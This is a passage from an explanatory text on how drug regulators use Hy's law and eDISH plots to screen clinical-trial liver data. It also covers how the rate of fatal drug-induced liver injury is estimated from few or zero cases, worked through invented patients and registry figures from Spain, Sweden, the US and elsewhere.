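A large trial produces tens of thousands of liver test results, so reviewers need a way to find the few patients whose records they should read closely. Since 2004 FDA has used a program called eDISH (evaluation of Drug-Induced Serious Hepatotoxicity), written by Ted Guo, a statistician at the agency. It plots each patient as one point, with the patient's highest ALT during the trial on the horizontal axis and highest bilirubin on the vertical axis, both as multiples of ULN. The axes are logarithmic so that ALT, which can rise a hundredfold, fits on the same chart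 as bilirubin, which varies much less.

Lines at 3×ULN for ALT and 2×ULN for bilirubin divide the chart into four quadrants:

| Quadrant | ALT | Bilirubin | Usual interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower left | Below the line | Below the line | Normal or nearly normal |
| Lower right ("Temple's corollary") | Above | Below | Liver-cell injury without loss of function |
| Upper left | Below | Above | Possible blocked bile flow, or a harmless cause such as Gilbert syndrome |
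| Upper right | Above | Above | Potential Hy's law case |

Senior named the lower right quadrant after Temple, who had noticed that drugs causing many more mild injuries than the comparison treatment were also more likely to produce Hy's law cases. The first component of FDA's definition appears on the plot as an excess of points in that quadrant. The invented patient is in the upper right quadrant, at 16 on the horizontal axis and 4.5 on the vertical axis.

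The plot does not show dates. Her ALT peaked on 11 May and her bilirubin a week later, as expected if liver damage caused the jaundice. A patient whose ALT rose briefly in March and who became jaundiced from a gallstone in September could appear at the same point. A patient whose bilirubin rose first could also appear there, although *Scientific opinion on the safety of green tea catechins* states that bilirubin must not rise before ALT in a Hy's law case, and that by convention it may peak up to two weeks after ALT. The plot also omits ALP, the main sign of blocked bile flow.

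The original program makes up for much of this by showing all four of a patient's liver tests over time when a reviewer clicks on that patient's point. A doctor's written account of the case supplies the rest. Senior gives the example of a 78-year-old man in the upper right quadrant who had been taking the comparison drug, warfarin. His record revealed an undiagnosed pancreatic cancer, which soon killed him. Many companies copied only the first plot, and some of their statisticians began to report patients in the upper right as cases of "biochemical Hy's law". Senior called this a profound misunderstanding, because the plot cannot diagnose patients and was meant only to select those who needed a diagnosis.

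A patient can also be missing from the upper right quadrant because the trial's database is incomplete. Nilsson, Crowe and colleagues (2020) raised this problem in *Clinical Trial Drug Safety Assessment for Studies and Submissions Impacted by COVID-19*, when the pandemic sent many trial patients to local laboratories. PHUSE's *Recommendations for Analyses and Displays Associated with Hepatotoxicity* (2024), guidance from a group that includes companies and FDA staff, warns more generally that blood tests from emergency visits are often missing from the data that companies submit. Suppose a hospital near the invented patient's home had done her tests on 11 and 18 May, and nobody had entered the results. Her recorded peaks would be 11×ULN for ALT and 1.5×ULN for bilirubin, which would put her among the mild injuries in the lower right. PHUSE recommends including unscheduled tests in any analysis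 of peak values, because the patients most likely to need a hospital are the ones the plot is meant to find.

### Different ways to define the injury

Researchers and regulators disagree about how to exclude jaundice from blocked bile flow. FDA's three components exclude only an ALP that is raised "initially", but for the list of possible cases that companies submit, FDA suggests an ALP below 2×ULN. The main alternative is to require a ratio of ALT to ALP (R) of at least 5.

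The two tests can give opposite results. A patient with ALT at 30×ULN and ALP at 3×ULN has an R of 10, which indicates hepatocellular injury, but exceeds the ALP limit. Another with ALT at 4×ULN and ALP at 1.5×ULN is within the limit, although an R of 2.7 indicates a mixed injury. The ALP limit is simple, but it may exclude some dangerous injuries. Health Canada's *Pre-market Evaluation of Hepatotoxicity in Health Products* (2012) notes that ALP exceeds 2×ULN in a third of potential Hy's law cases and that liver failure can follow in such patients, yet it keeps the limit in its definition. Avigan's slides require both a low ALP and an R above 5, which would exclude both example patients.

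*HLA Alleles Influence the Clinical Signature of Amoxicillin-Clavulanate Hepatotoxicity* shows how much the choice can matter. The researchers applied several definitions to the same 75 patients, each time also requiring bilirubin above 2×ULN:

| Test for liver-cell injury | Patients who qualify | Share with cholestatic or mixed injury |
|---|---|---|
| ALT above 3×ULN | 47 | 60% |
| ALT at least 5×ULN | 37 | 49% |
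| ALT at least 10×ULN | 19 | 26% |
| R at least 5 | 19 | None |

R excluded all the cholestatic and mixed injuries, but only because the researchers also used R to classify them. Amoxicillin-clavulanate usually causes cholestatic or mixed injury, so the difference would be smaller for most other drugs. FDA's suggested limit would have excluded three of the 19 patients who met the R test, because their ALP was between 2 and 4×ULN.

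A drawback of R is that it changes during the illness. The invented patient's R is 5.3 on 28 April, 14.5 when her ALT peaks on 11 May, and 2.2 on 15 June, when her injury would seem mixed. Health Canada mentions a version that uses the values at peak ALT instead of those from the first test.

A newer variant of R, called nR, replaces ALT in the formula with whichever of ALT and AST is the higher multiple of its ULN. *Aspartate aminotransferase and model for end-stage liver disease reliably predict mortality* (2026) defines "new Hy's law" as an nR of at least 5 with bilirubin above 2×ULN. A patient with ALT at 4×ULN, AST at 8×ULN and ALP at 1.2×ULN has an R of 3.3 but an nR of 6.7, so only the new version counts the injury as hepatocellular. Using nR includes patients whose injury mainly raises AST, but it also produces more false positives, because heavy drinking and muscle damage tend to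 raise AST more than ALT.

The same paper applies the original thresholds when doctors recognise the injury. This suits a hospital doctor, who has to judge the danger from the results at hand and whose patients are often jaundiced on arrival, but it works badly in trials, where frequent testing finds injuries before bilirubin has risen. The invented patient's bilirubin was normal on 28 April, so she would never have been a case by this definition. A death rate measured under one definition may therefore not apply to cases a trial counts under another.

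Health Canada also allows a clinically significant INR above 1.5 to replace raised bilirubin if bile flow is not blocked. This avoids the problem of Gilbert syndrome and can detect a failing liver in a patient who is not jaundiced. But anticoagulants such as warfarin are meant to raise the INR, so the substitute is of little use in patients who take them.

Some studies apply the Hy's law thresholds without judging what caused the injury. *Etiology-Based Comparative Evaluation of Toxic Hepatitis in a Tertiary Referral Cohort*, a 2026 study whose patients included people with mushroom poisoning, used them as a sign of severe injury from any source and stated explicitly that meeting them was not evidence against a drug. Counting the patients who meet the thresholds is quicker and more repeatable than having a panel judge the cause of each case, but it can't show what a particular drug will do.

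### Patients whose liver tests start out abnormal

All these definitions assume that the patient's liver tests were normal, or nearly so, before the first dose. Amirzadegan and colleagues set the boundary at an ALT of about 2 to 3×ULN and a bilirubin of 2×ULN. In one trial they examined, about a third of the 92 patients, all with a severe chronic liver disease, already met both Hy's law thresholds before they took the drug or placebo. An eDISH plot would place these patients in the upper right quadrant even if their livers improved during treatment.

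One remedy is to compare each patient's results with their own starting values. FDA's guidance does this when it recommends close observation for patients whose aminotransferases were already raised at baseline and then double. A modified plot, mDISH, expresses peak ALT and bilirubin as multiples of the patient's baseline. It shows whether liver tests worsened more on the drug than on placebo, but not how sick each patient is. A patient whose ALT goes from 20 to 100 units per litre appears level with one whose ALT goes from 200 to 1,000, because both values rose fivefold. A patient who starts the trial jaundiced and whose bilirubin then doubles may be in more danger than either, yet that bilirubin is plotted at only twice baseline. Amirzadegan and colleagues therefore advise against drawing the Hy's law quadrants on this plot.

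They propose keeping the ordinary thresholds and tracking how patients move between the four quadrants. A Sankey plot uses bands, whose widths represent numbers of patients, to show which quadrant people started in and the worst one they reached. In the trial of 92, 13 patients on the drug moved to a worse quadrant, compared with 15 on placebo, so the plot showed no sign of harm. In another trial, of 1,019 people with a different liver disease, the drug group had more improvement and more deterioration than the placebo group. Five patients newly entered the Hy's law quadrant, four of whom had started with normal or nearly normal tests. A second plot identifies the individual patients for review. The method's weakness is that someone who starts in the worst quadrant can deteriorate badly without changing quadrant.

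For people with fatty liver disease, the same authors suggest a simpler chart, provided the trial excludes anyone with jaundice at the start. It shows each patient's starting ALT and a bar for the largest change during treatment, with a different colour for patients who became jaundiced. But because each bar shows only the largest change in either direction, the chart can miss an injury in a patient whose ALT fell a long way and then rose by less. The authors plan a version that shows only increases.

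Cases are harder to identify in patients with cholestatic disease, because the disease itself may raise their bilirubin and ALP at baseline. Amirzadegan and colleagues describe a 2022 study of children with Alagille syndrome, an inherited disease that impairs bile flow. The investigators used eDISH, mDISH and a third plot showing how far each child's results had risen above baseline, in multiples of ULN. The third plot does not exaggerate small changes in children with low starting values, but it does not show which children had the highest readings, and comparing three charts is slow. The quadrant-tracking method does not solve this problem either, because it follows ALT and bilirubin but not ALP.

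In cancer trials, liver tumours and earlier treatments often alter liver test results. In the main proposal for dealing with this, from 2013, researchers used pooled data from past cancer trials to set new dividing lines for the eDISH quadrants. PHUSE still cites it as an example of thresholds adapted to one field. Lines based on what is usual in cancer patients should produce fewer false alarms. But Amirzadegan and colleagues point out that nobody knows whether patients beyond the new lines have a distinctive risk of dying from DILI, so the number of such patients cannot be used to estimate how many deaths to expect.

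## Calculating the rate of fatal injury from a few cases

Once a panel has confirmed the Hy's law cases in a trial, a short calculation gives an estimate of how many later users will die or need a transplant:

*rate of severe DILI = (rate of Hy's law cases × progression ratio) + rate of severe cases that bypass the precursor*

The rate of Hy's law cases is the number of confirmed cases divided by the number of patients who took the drug. The progression ratio is the share of those cases that end in death or a transplant, which FDA takes to be about one in ten.

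The last term covers patients whose injury becomes severe without first causing liver-cell damage with jaundice. FDA gives the example of benoxaprofen, an arthritis drug that impaired bile flow and, over many months, fatally injured some patients, especially elderly ones. Trials rarely provide a basis for estimating this term, and FDA's calculations leave it out. FDA describes the rate of severe DILI as "at least" a tenth of the rate of Hy's law cases in one passage and "roughly" a tenth in another. "At least" is the safer reading because the missing term can't be negative.

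The calculation also depends on four assumptions:

- The trial patients resemble later users in their susceptibility, their dose and how long they take the drug.
- The panel has judged the cause of each case correctly, and the trial has missed no cases.
- Injuries in the trial develop as far as they would in ordinary use.
- The progression ratio, which researchers measured in people injured by other drugs, also holds for the new one.

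Real trials usually violate the first three to some extent, and reviewers can partly correct for that.

### The rule of three

Suppose that a fraction *p* of patients develop Hy's law injury and that *n* patients take the drug. The chance that all of them escape is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, the chance of seeing none must be 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*. So *n* × *p* is about 3, which gives two useful results:

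*n* ≈ 3/*p* and *p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who report no complications from an operation they have performed more than 30 times. For 30 patients, the rule gives an upper limit of 10%, while the exact figure is 9.5%. For 3,000 patients, the two are practically identical.

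The first result, *n* ≈ 3/*p*, gives the size of trial needed to see an event. It shows how much a company gains by looking for the precursor instead of the death:

| Event | True rate | Patients for an even chance of seeing one | Patients for a 95% chance | Chance that 3,000 patients include none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death or transplant | 1 in 10,000 | 6,900 | 30,000 | 74% |
| Hy's law case | 1 in 1,000 | 690 | 3,000 | 5% |

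The precursor is ten times more common than fatal injury, so a trial to detect it can be ten times smaller, small enough to fit within the usual size of a trial programme.

### What a trial with no cases rules out

The second result, *p* ≈ 3/*n*, applies when a trial finds no Hy's law cases. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none becomes a case, the true rate of such cases is at most about 1 in 1,000, with 95% confidence. This means that if the true rate were 1 in 1,000 or higher, a trial of this size would have at most a 5% chance of finding none. If one in ten Hy's law cases progresses to severe DILI, the rate of severe DILI is at most about 1 in 10,000.

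Among a million users, this limit still allows 100 deaths or transplants and another 900 cases of jaundice followed by recovery. Most drugs withdrawn for liver toxicity caused severe injury at about this rate or less, so even a trial programme of 3,000 patients with no Hy's law cases cannot show that a new drug is safer than those drugs. To lower the limit to 10 deaths or transplants per million users, a company would need 30,000 patients without a Hy's law case. The Institute of Medicine's *Accelerating the Development of Biomarkers for Drug Safety* (2009) cites an FDA review of 26 drug applications, 13 of them for drugs known to be toxic to the liver. Hy's law cases were rare in the trials, even for drugs that later proved able to cause severe injury.

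The limit is a worst case, so a reviewer who treats 100 deaths per million as the expected toll will usually be too pessimistic. Combining several such limits makes the error larger. For example, using a progression ratio of 15% as a second worst case would raise the figure to 150 per million, although both worst cases are unlikely to be true at once. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* raises this objection to the rule of three, arguing that combining limits compounds the pessimism beyond the intended 5%.

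*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends a Bayesian calculation instead. The reviewer starts with a prior, which describes how plausible each possible rate seemed before the trial, and updates it with the results. When a trial has found no cases, the choice of prior matters, even between standard priors that are meant to be neutral. If the prior makes every rate from 0 to 100% equally plausible, 3,000 patients without a case give an average estimate of about 1 in 3,000 for Hy's law cases, or 33 deaths or transplants per million users. The Jeffreys prior, another neutral choice, gives half that.

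The paper therefore favours priors that include what is already known. For a new drug, that could be the record of chemically similar drugs or the number of patients with very high aminotransferases. FDA also wants companies to consider marked aminotransferase rises when they interpret a trial without Hy's law cases, but it gives no formula.

### Two cases among 1,200 patients

Suppose 1,200 people take a migraine drug in its trials and 600 take a placebo. A panel confirms two Hy's law cases among those on the drug, and both patients recover. The rate of Hy's law cases is 2 in 1,200, or 1 in 600. A tenth of that is 1 in 6,000, or about 167 deaths or transplants per million users.

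Two cases are too few for a precise estimate. The exact 95% interval for the rate of Hy's law cases runs from about 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 166. A trial of this size would have a 2.5% chance of producing two or more cases at the lower rate, and a 2.5% chance of producing two or fewer at the higher rate. With a progression ratio of 10%, the rate of severe DILI could be anywhere from about 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 1,660.

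The progression ratio is uncertain too. This table gives the expected deaths or transplants per million users if it is really 5% or 15%:

| Progression ratio | Lower end of interval | Best estimate | Upper end of interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 83 | 300 |
| 10% | 20 | 167 | 600 |
| 15% | 30 | 250 | 900 |

The values in the table range from 10 to 900, a factor of 90. The small number of cases accounts for a factor of 30, and uncertainty in the ratio accounts for a factor of only 3. Both quantities are at an extreme at each end of this range. If 5% and 15% are the ends of a 95% interval for the ratio, and the two errors are independent, a standard approximation gives a combined interval of roughly 18 to 640. This is hardly wider than the interval of 20 to 600 for a fixed ratio of 10%, so a larger trial would improve the estimate far more than a better measurement of the ratio would.

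The Institute of Medicine describes an unnamed drug for a chronic disease. Two of about 4,000 patients had raised ALT and bilirubin. If both were true Hy's law cases, the formula gives about 50 deaths or transplants per million users, with an interval of 6 to 180. Before it would approve the drug, FDA required a new study in which 10,000 patients would take it for a year and another 10,000 a comparison treatment. If the study had found no further cases, the combined result of two in 14,000 would have lowered the estimate to 14 per million and the upper end of the interval to about 50.

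### Counting only the cases the drug caused

The calculation requires confirmed cases, because including potential ones can greatly inflate the result. *Methodology to Assess Clinical Liver Safety Data* (Merz, Lee and colleagues, 2014) shows an eDISH plot with 12 patients on the study drug in the Hy's law quadrant. In nine of them, bilirubin peaked at the same time as ALT or later. Only one of the nine had peaks less than four weeks apart and an ALT-to-ALP ratio indicating hepatocellular injury. Entering 12 cases in the formula instead of one would make the estimated rate of fatal injury 12 times as high. Merz, Lee and colleagues warn that this sorting cannot replace a full review of all 12 patients, because a patient's highest readings can hide an earlier episode that qualifies.

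The control group shows how often such cases occur without the drug, so reviewers can subtract its rate from the drug group's. In a trial of nintedanib, a drug for scarring of the lungs, one of 332 patients on the drug and one of 331 on placebo met the Hy's law criteria. The difference between the rates is almost zero, even though aminotransferases reached 3×ULN in 14% of patients on nintedanib and only 2% on placebo, according to *Safety and tolerability of nintedanib*.

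With so few cases, though, the difference between the groups is mostly chance. *Safety and efficacy of pyronaridine–artesunate paediatric granules* reports potential Hy's law cases in 2 of 650 children on one malaria treatment and 3 of 349 on another. The first treatment's rate was about a third of the second's, but the 95% interval for that ratio ran from less than 0.1 to nearly 2. In the invented migraine trial, two cases unrelated to the drug would both fall in the larger drug group 44% of the time. PHUSE notes that trials are generally too small to detect an imbalance in Hy's law cases, so the conclusion depends heavily on the panel's judgement of each case.

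Reviewers must also avoid correcting for other causes twice. If the panel has already removed cases with another explanation from the drug group, subtracting every potential case in the control group would make the drug look too safe. The panel should judge both groups by the same standard, without knowing which patients took the drug. Suppose one placebo patient in the migraine trial also had raised ALT and bilirubin. If the panel blamed a gallstone, there would be nothing to subtract. If it judged the injury drug-induced, the placebo rate would be 1 in 600, the same as the drug's, and the estimate would fall to zero.

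Data from earlier trials can give a steadier background rate than one small control group. *Background incidence of liver chemistry abnormalities in a clinical trial population* (Weil, Bains and colleagues, 2008) pooled 28 trials with 18,672 participants whose diseases do not usually affect the liver. Their average age was 44 and 92% were women, so the rates might not apply to a trial of older men with heart disease.

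### Short treatment

A patient who takes a drug for a week provides little information about an injury that usually begins in the third month. FDA therefore suggests that companies also report rates for patients who took the drug for some minimum time, such as a month. Suppose both cases in the migraine trial began after two months of treatment, and only 800 of the 1,200 patients took the drug that long. The rate among them is 2 in 800, and the estimate for severe DILI rises from 1 in 6,000 to 1 in 4,000.

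Finding no cases is also weaker evidence when treatment was short. If only 1,000 of 3,000 patients took the drug long enough to be at risk, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3 in 1,000 for Hy's law cases. The upper limit for severe DILI is then 300 per million users, rather than the 100 per million it would be if all 3,000 had taken the drug long enough.

Another method is to divide the number of cases by the total time patients spent on the drug, so that groups with different lengths of follow-up can be compared. *Safety and tolerability of elinzanetant*, which pools four trials of a drug for menopausal symptoms, reports aminotransferase rises above 3×ULN in this way. The share of patients with such a rise was 0.5% over 12 weeks and 1.2% over 52 weeks, but the rates were nearly the same, at 2.05 and 2.11 per 100 person-years.

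Person-years are misleading if the risk changes during treatment. Twelve thousand people who take a drug for one month contribute as many person-years as a thousand who take it for a year. If the injury takes three months to appear, the first group will have no cases, however dangerous the drug is. To predict harm after approval, reviewers also need to know how long ordinary patients will take the drug, which may be much longer than trial participants did.

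### Early stopping

Trial doctors often stop a drug when ALT is high but bilirubin is still normal. The Institute of Medicine points out that some of those patients would have become Hy's law cases if they had kept taking the drug, so the trial underestimates how many cases would occur among people whose blood nobody tests.

A reviewer can estimate the shortfall by assuming that some share of these patients would have progressed. Suppose doctors in the migraine trial stopped the drug in 20 patients because their ALT had passed 8×ULN, and all 20 recovered without jaundice. If the drug is like tacrine, none of them would have progressed and the count stays at two. The Institute of Medicine suggests that with the most dangerous drugs, perhaps one in ten patients with raised ALT would develop a serious injury if they continued. That would bring the count to four and double the estimate for severe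 DILI to 1 in 3,000. If the reviewer also counts only the 800 patients who took the drug for more than two months, the estimate becomes 1 in 2,000, three times the original figure.

Nobody can measure the missing share without leaving patients on a drug that may be injuring them, so reviewers can only try a range of values. The same problem affects a trial with no cases. If doctors stopped the drug in many patients with high ALT, that may be why none developed jaundice.

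Early stopping may also lower the share of Hy's law cases that end in death, although PHUSE warns that it does not always prevent liver failure. The recovery of both patients in the migraine trial therefore does not justify using a smaller progression ratio. Even if stopping had no benefit and each patient had a 10% risk of death or transplant, there would be an 81% chance that both recovered.

### Whether this patient will die and whether this drug will kill

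Hy's law is a weak guide for a doctor who wants to know whether a jaundiced patient will die, because about nine in ten patients who meet the definition recover. *Biomarkers in DILI* criticises the rule on these grounds. *Use of Hy's law and a new composite algorithm* (2014) describes an attempt to do better, using records of 771 patients in the Spanish DILI registry to develop a model that predicts which patients will develop acute liver failure. Senior objected to calling laboratory tests "predictive" and preferred "diagnostic", since they show what has happened to a patient so far.

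A 10% risk is easily high enough for a doctor to stop the drug, because stopping it usually does the patient little harm, but it is far too low to justify a liver transplant, which nine out of ten such patients would not need.

A regulator needs to know whether the drug will kill some of its users, but not which ones. If a million people take the migraine drug, the formula predicts about 1,670 Hy's law cases. Each patient will probably survive, but almost certainly not all of them will. If each has a 10% risk of death or transplant, the chance of at least one such outcome passes 95% after 29 cases.

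This conclusion holds even though the estimated rate is so imprecise. At 10 deaths or transplants per million users, the lowest figure in the table, the chance that a million users would include none is about 1 in 22,000. So if the drug caused the two cases in the trial, at least one death or transplant among a million users is almost certain.

The main doubt is therefore whether the drug caused the injuries, which helps explain why FDA gives two cases so much more weight than one. Suppose the panel thinks each case is 75% likely to be due to the drug. With one case, there is a 25% chance that the drug did not cause it. With two, the chance that the drug caused neither is about 6% if the judgements are independent. They may not be, because, for example, an undetected outbreak of hepatitis at one hospital could explain both cases.

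A test that helps doctors treat patients could still be a poor way to judge a drug. If a blood test turned positive only in people who would die without a transplant, doctors would value it, but positive results would be as rare as the deaths, and a company would again need 30,000 patients to have a good chance of seeing one. A raised ALT is common but, as tacrine showed, not specific. Hy's law cases are about ten times as common as the deaths, and in 2009 FDA knew of no drug that had caused them in trials and then proved free of severe DILI in wider use.

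## Where the one-in-ten figure comes from and how well it holds

Zimmerman's range was 10 to 50%, and its lower end became the progression ratio. The range was wide because some drugs killed a much larger share of patients with hepatocellular jaundice than other drugs did. It may also have been too high. Zimmerman relied partly on consultations and published reports, and doctors are more likely to seek advice or publish a case when a patient is dying than when a patient recovers. As FDA notes, his figures also date from before transplantation, when a patient whose liver failed had little chance of being saved.

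In 2005 a Spanish and a Swedish group published the two large patient counts that FDA cites in support of its ratio.

### The counts from Spain and Sweden

In 1994 a network of Spanish doctors began to report suspected cases of DILI on a standard form, and a central group judged the cause of each. *Drug-induced liver injury: an analysis of 461 incidences* (Andrade, Lucena and colleagues, 2005) covers the 461 cases accepted out of 570 submitted in the first ten years. More than half were hepatocellular. Among the hepatocellular patients, 11.7% of those who already had jaundice when they sought treatment died or received a transplant, compared with 3.8% of those without jaundice.

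The Swedish study used reports to the country's drug safety committee rather than a network of this kind. For *Outcome and prognostic markers in severe drug-induced liver disease*, Björnsson and Olsson (2005) reviewed every suspected liver reaction reported between 1970 and 2004 and kept the 784 in which bilirubin was at least 2×ULN.

| Pattern of injury | Patients | Died or received a transplant |
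|---|---|---|
| Hepatocellular | 409 | 12.7% |
| Cholestatic | 206 | 7.8% |
| Mixed | 169 | 2.4% |
| All | 784 | 9.2% |

FDA summarizes the two studies as showing that about 10% of patients with jaundice or raised bilirubin died or needed a transplant. That matches the bottom row for Sweden, but Hy's law counts only hepatocellular injuries, and the Swedish figure for those is closer to one in eight (95% interval about 10 to 16%). The Swedish data therefore fit FDA's "at least one-tenth" better than its "roughly one-tenth".

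The Swedish table also gives some idea of how many severe cases FDA's calculation leaves out because they occur without the precursor. Its percentages correspond to 52 deaths or transplants after hepatocellular injury and 20 after cholestatic or mixed injury, so more than a quarter of the worst outcomes occurred in patients who would not have been Hy's law cases. In the European registry described in *A new framework for advancing in drug‐induced liver injury research*, two of the three liver-related deaths followed cholestatic injury. Patients with cholestatic or mixed injury may have taken different drugs from those with hepatocellular injury, so reviewers can't just add a quarter or a third to the estimate for a new drug.

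### Later groups of patients

Stephens, Robles-Diaz and colleagues (2021), in *Comprehensive analysis and insights gained from long-term experience*, analysed 843 patients enrolled in the Spanish registry up to 2018. Of the 482 with hepatocellular injury, about 318 were jaundiced, and 26 died of liver disease or received a transplant. If all 26 were jaundiced, the rate of death or transplant among jaundiced patients would be at most about 8%, down from 11.7% in the registry's first ten years. Part of the drop may come from counting only liver-related deaths. Including the five hepatocellular patients who died of other causes raises the upper limit to about 10%. Stephens and colleagues found no difference in severity between patients enrolled in the first ten years and later ones, so the lower figure is weak evidence that the injury has become less deadly.

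The *CSH guidelines for the diagnosis and treatment of drug-induced liver injury* report that, of 660 adults in the US Drug-Induced Liver Injury Network, 30 received a transplant within six months and 32 died, though liver injury directly caused only about half of the deaths. Yang and colleagues report that 10% of the network's patients died or needed a transplant within two years, and that the drug injury played a major or contributory part in 80% of those outcomes. Both figures include patients who never had jaundice. The closest US equivalent to the progression ratio is the 12% of patients meeting the nR version of Hy's law, which uses the higher of ALT and AST, who died of the injury within two years.

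That US figure appears in *Aspartate aminotransferase and model for end-stage liver disease reliably predict mortality*, which mainly covers 268 patients at a university hospital in Munich. When doctors recognised the injury, 153 patients met the ALT and bilirubin thresholds of the standard version, and 26 of them (17%) died or received a transplant. Of the 125 who met the nR version, 25 (20%) did. The patient counts show that the 28% listed for the standard version in the paper's table of predictive values belongs to a different test in the same table.

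Yang and colleagues tracked ALT and bilirubin over time in the Beijing patients, who did much better. Of the 449 whose ALT reached 3×ULN and bilirubin 2.5×ULN, about 11 (2.4%) died of liver disease or received a transplant.

| Patients | Who was counted | Died or received a transplant |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden, 1970–2004 | Hepatocellular injury, bilirubin at least 2×ULN | 12.7% |
| Spain, 1994–2004 | Hepatocellular injury, jaundice at the start | 11.7% |
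| Spain, 1994–2018 | Hepatocellular injury with jaundice | At most about 8% (liver-related) |
| US network | nR at least 5, bilirubin above 2×ULN | 12% (deaths from the injury) |
| Munich, 2026 | ALT above 3×ULN, bilirubin above 2×ULN | 17% |
| Beijing, 2022 | ALT at least 3×ULN, bilirubin at least 2.5×ULN | 2.4% |

Most of these figures are near one in ten, but the groups differ in which injuries qualified, which deaths counted and, above all, which drugs the patients had taken. In the Beijing group, most patients had taken herbal products or supplements.

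### How far the ratio varies between drugs

In Sweden, 6 of the 15 patients with hepatocellular jaundice from the anaesthetic halothane died or received a transplant, but none of the 32 injured by the antibiotic erythromycin did. The numbers are small, and the researchers picked the two extremes from a longer list of drugs. Even so, if both drugs carried the same risk, all six deaths or transplants would fall in the halothane group only about once in 2,000 times. The upper limit on the risk for erythromycin is about 9% by the rule of three, while the 95% interval for halothane starts at 16%.

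Stephens and colleagues made a similar comparison in Spain, using the nR version of Hy's law. Four of 12 patients injured by flutamide, a prostate cancer drug, died or received a transplant, as did 4 of 16 injured by combinations of tuberculosis drugs. No patient injured by atorvastatin, diclofenac, anabolic steroids or isoniazid alone died or received a transplant. This evidence is weaker than the Swedish contrast, because the intervals for flutamide and the tuberculosis combinations both extend down to 10% or lower. Isoniazid is also a well-established cause of fatal liver failure, so its result shows that a short run of recoveries can be misleading.

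Devarbhavi and Andrade also note that amoxicillin-clavulanate is the most common cause of DILI in the United States and Spain but seldom leads to acute liver failure. They contrast it with tuberculosis drugs, which account for 63 to 72% of drug-induced liver failure in two Indian studies. A registry's average therefore depends on what doctors in that country prescribe. If Spanish doctors had prescribed less amoxicillin-clavulanate and more tuberculosis treatment, their registry would probably have produced a higher figure, even if each drug was just as dangerous as before.

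Nobody knows where in this range a new drug's ratio will fall. In the invented migraine trial, two cases among 1,200 patients gave an estimate of 167 deaths or transplants per million users at a ratio of 10%. At halothane's ratio of 40%, the same two cases would give 667. That is just above 600, the upper end of the first estimate's interval, which allows only for the small number of cases. A few more cases would narrow that interval but would not be enough to measure the drug's own ratio.

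### Testing the rule on individual patients

Researchers have also tested how well Hy's law predicts which patients will develop liver failure, usually with three measures. Sensitivity is the share of liver failure cases that the test flags in advance. Specificity is the share of other patients that it leaves unflagged. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who develop liver failure. The progression ratio is a positive predictive value in which the flagged patients are confirmed Hy's law cases and the outcome is death or transplant.

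Robles-Diaz and colleagues, in *Use of Hy's law and a new composite algorithm*, compared three versions of the rule in 771 Spanish patients, 32 of whom developed acute liver failure. All three required bilirubin above 2×ULN when doctors recognised the injury. The last column is calculated here from the other two and the number of liver failures.

| Test for liver-cell injury | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
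|---|---|---|---|
| ALT above 3×ULN | 90% | 44% | About 7% |
| R at least 5 | 83% | 67% | About 10% |
| nR at least 5 | 90% | 63% | About 10% |

Requiring a hepatocellular pattern excludes many patients who would have recovered anyway, which raises the share who develop liver failure to about one in ten. A table in Devarbhavi and Andrade's 2025 review lists the nR version with 63% sensitivity and 90% specificity, which swaps the two figures from the original result. If the review's figures were correct, the predictive value would be about 21%, twice as high as the original figures give.

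Excluding patients with an ALP above 2×ULN, as FDA suggests for its list of possible cases, would not improve the prediction in the same way. According to Ortega-Alonso and colleagues, Spanish patients who met the criteria with an ALP above that limit had no better outcomes than those with a lower ALP.

Hy's law did much worse in ordinary medical care. Lo Re (2024), in *Clinical Prediction of Hepatotoxicity & Comparative Hepatic Safety of Medications*, summarises a study, first published in 2015, of the records of 15,353 people with suspected DILI at Kaiser Permanente, a large health system in northern California. The blood-test criteria for Hy's law flagged 15 of the 22 patients who developed acute liver failure (a sensitivity of 68%), with a specificity of 92%. Of all the patients who met the criteria, 2% developed acute liver failure (the positive predictive value).

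As in Senior's example of a screening test, most of the positive results were wrong because the harm was so rare. The California figures imply that about 0.2% of the patients developed liver failure. The next table applies the same sensitivity and specificity to groups of 10,000 patients with different rates of liver failure.

| Share who develop liver failure | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Positive predictive value |
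|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 680 | 720 | 49% |
| 4% | 272 | 768 | 26% |
| 1% | 68 | 792 | 8% |
| 0.2% | 14 | 798 | 2% |

The number of wrongly flagged patients hardly changes from row to row, because nearly everyone in each group avoids liver failure, but the number correctly flagged falls almost fiftyfold.

Real groups differ in more than how common liver failure is. In the Spanish registry, where liver failure occurred in about 4% of patients, the ALT version had a specificity of 44% rather than 92% and a predictive value of about 7% rather than 26%. Registry patients are much sicker than the average person with a suspected drug injury. Most are jaundiced, so most of those who recover also meet the bilirubin threshold.

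### What the Californian result means for the ratio

The Californian result could be compatible with the registries, even though only 2% of people who met the thresholds developed liver failure and some of those recover without a transplant. Lo Re counted patients by their blood tests, so the 2% applies to potential Hy's law cases, many of whom could have been jaundiced for another reason. The 15 correctly flagged patients and the predictive value of 2% imply that about 750 people met the criteria. If a panel had found another explanation for 600 of them, which is only a guess, the 15 would have been a tenth of those left, matching a progression ratio of 10%.

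Severity explains part of the difference too. Lo Re tested the composite algorithm from Spain, which mainly selects patients with very high AST and bilirubin. It flagged only 3 of the 22 patients who developed liver failure, but 15% of the patients it flagged developed liver failure. So even in ordinary care, patients about as sick as those in the registries had a risk of liver failure similar to the registries' ratio.

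Seven of the 22 patients with liver failure did not meet the Hy's law criteria when doctors first diagnosed the injury, so sensitivity was also low. Some of the seven probably became jaundiced later. Acetaminophen may account for others, since it can cause liver failure before bilirubin rises very high. It caused 18 of the 32 drug-induced liver failures that Lo Re's team confirmed across the health system. The team devised a score based on bilirubin and platelet count that flagged 20 of the 22. But the score also flagged 24% of the patients who did not develop liver failure, three times as many as Hy's law did, so an even smaller share of the patients it flagged developed liver failure.

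### Severe cases are more likely to reach a registry

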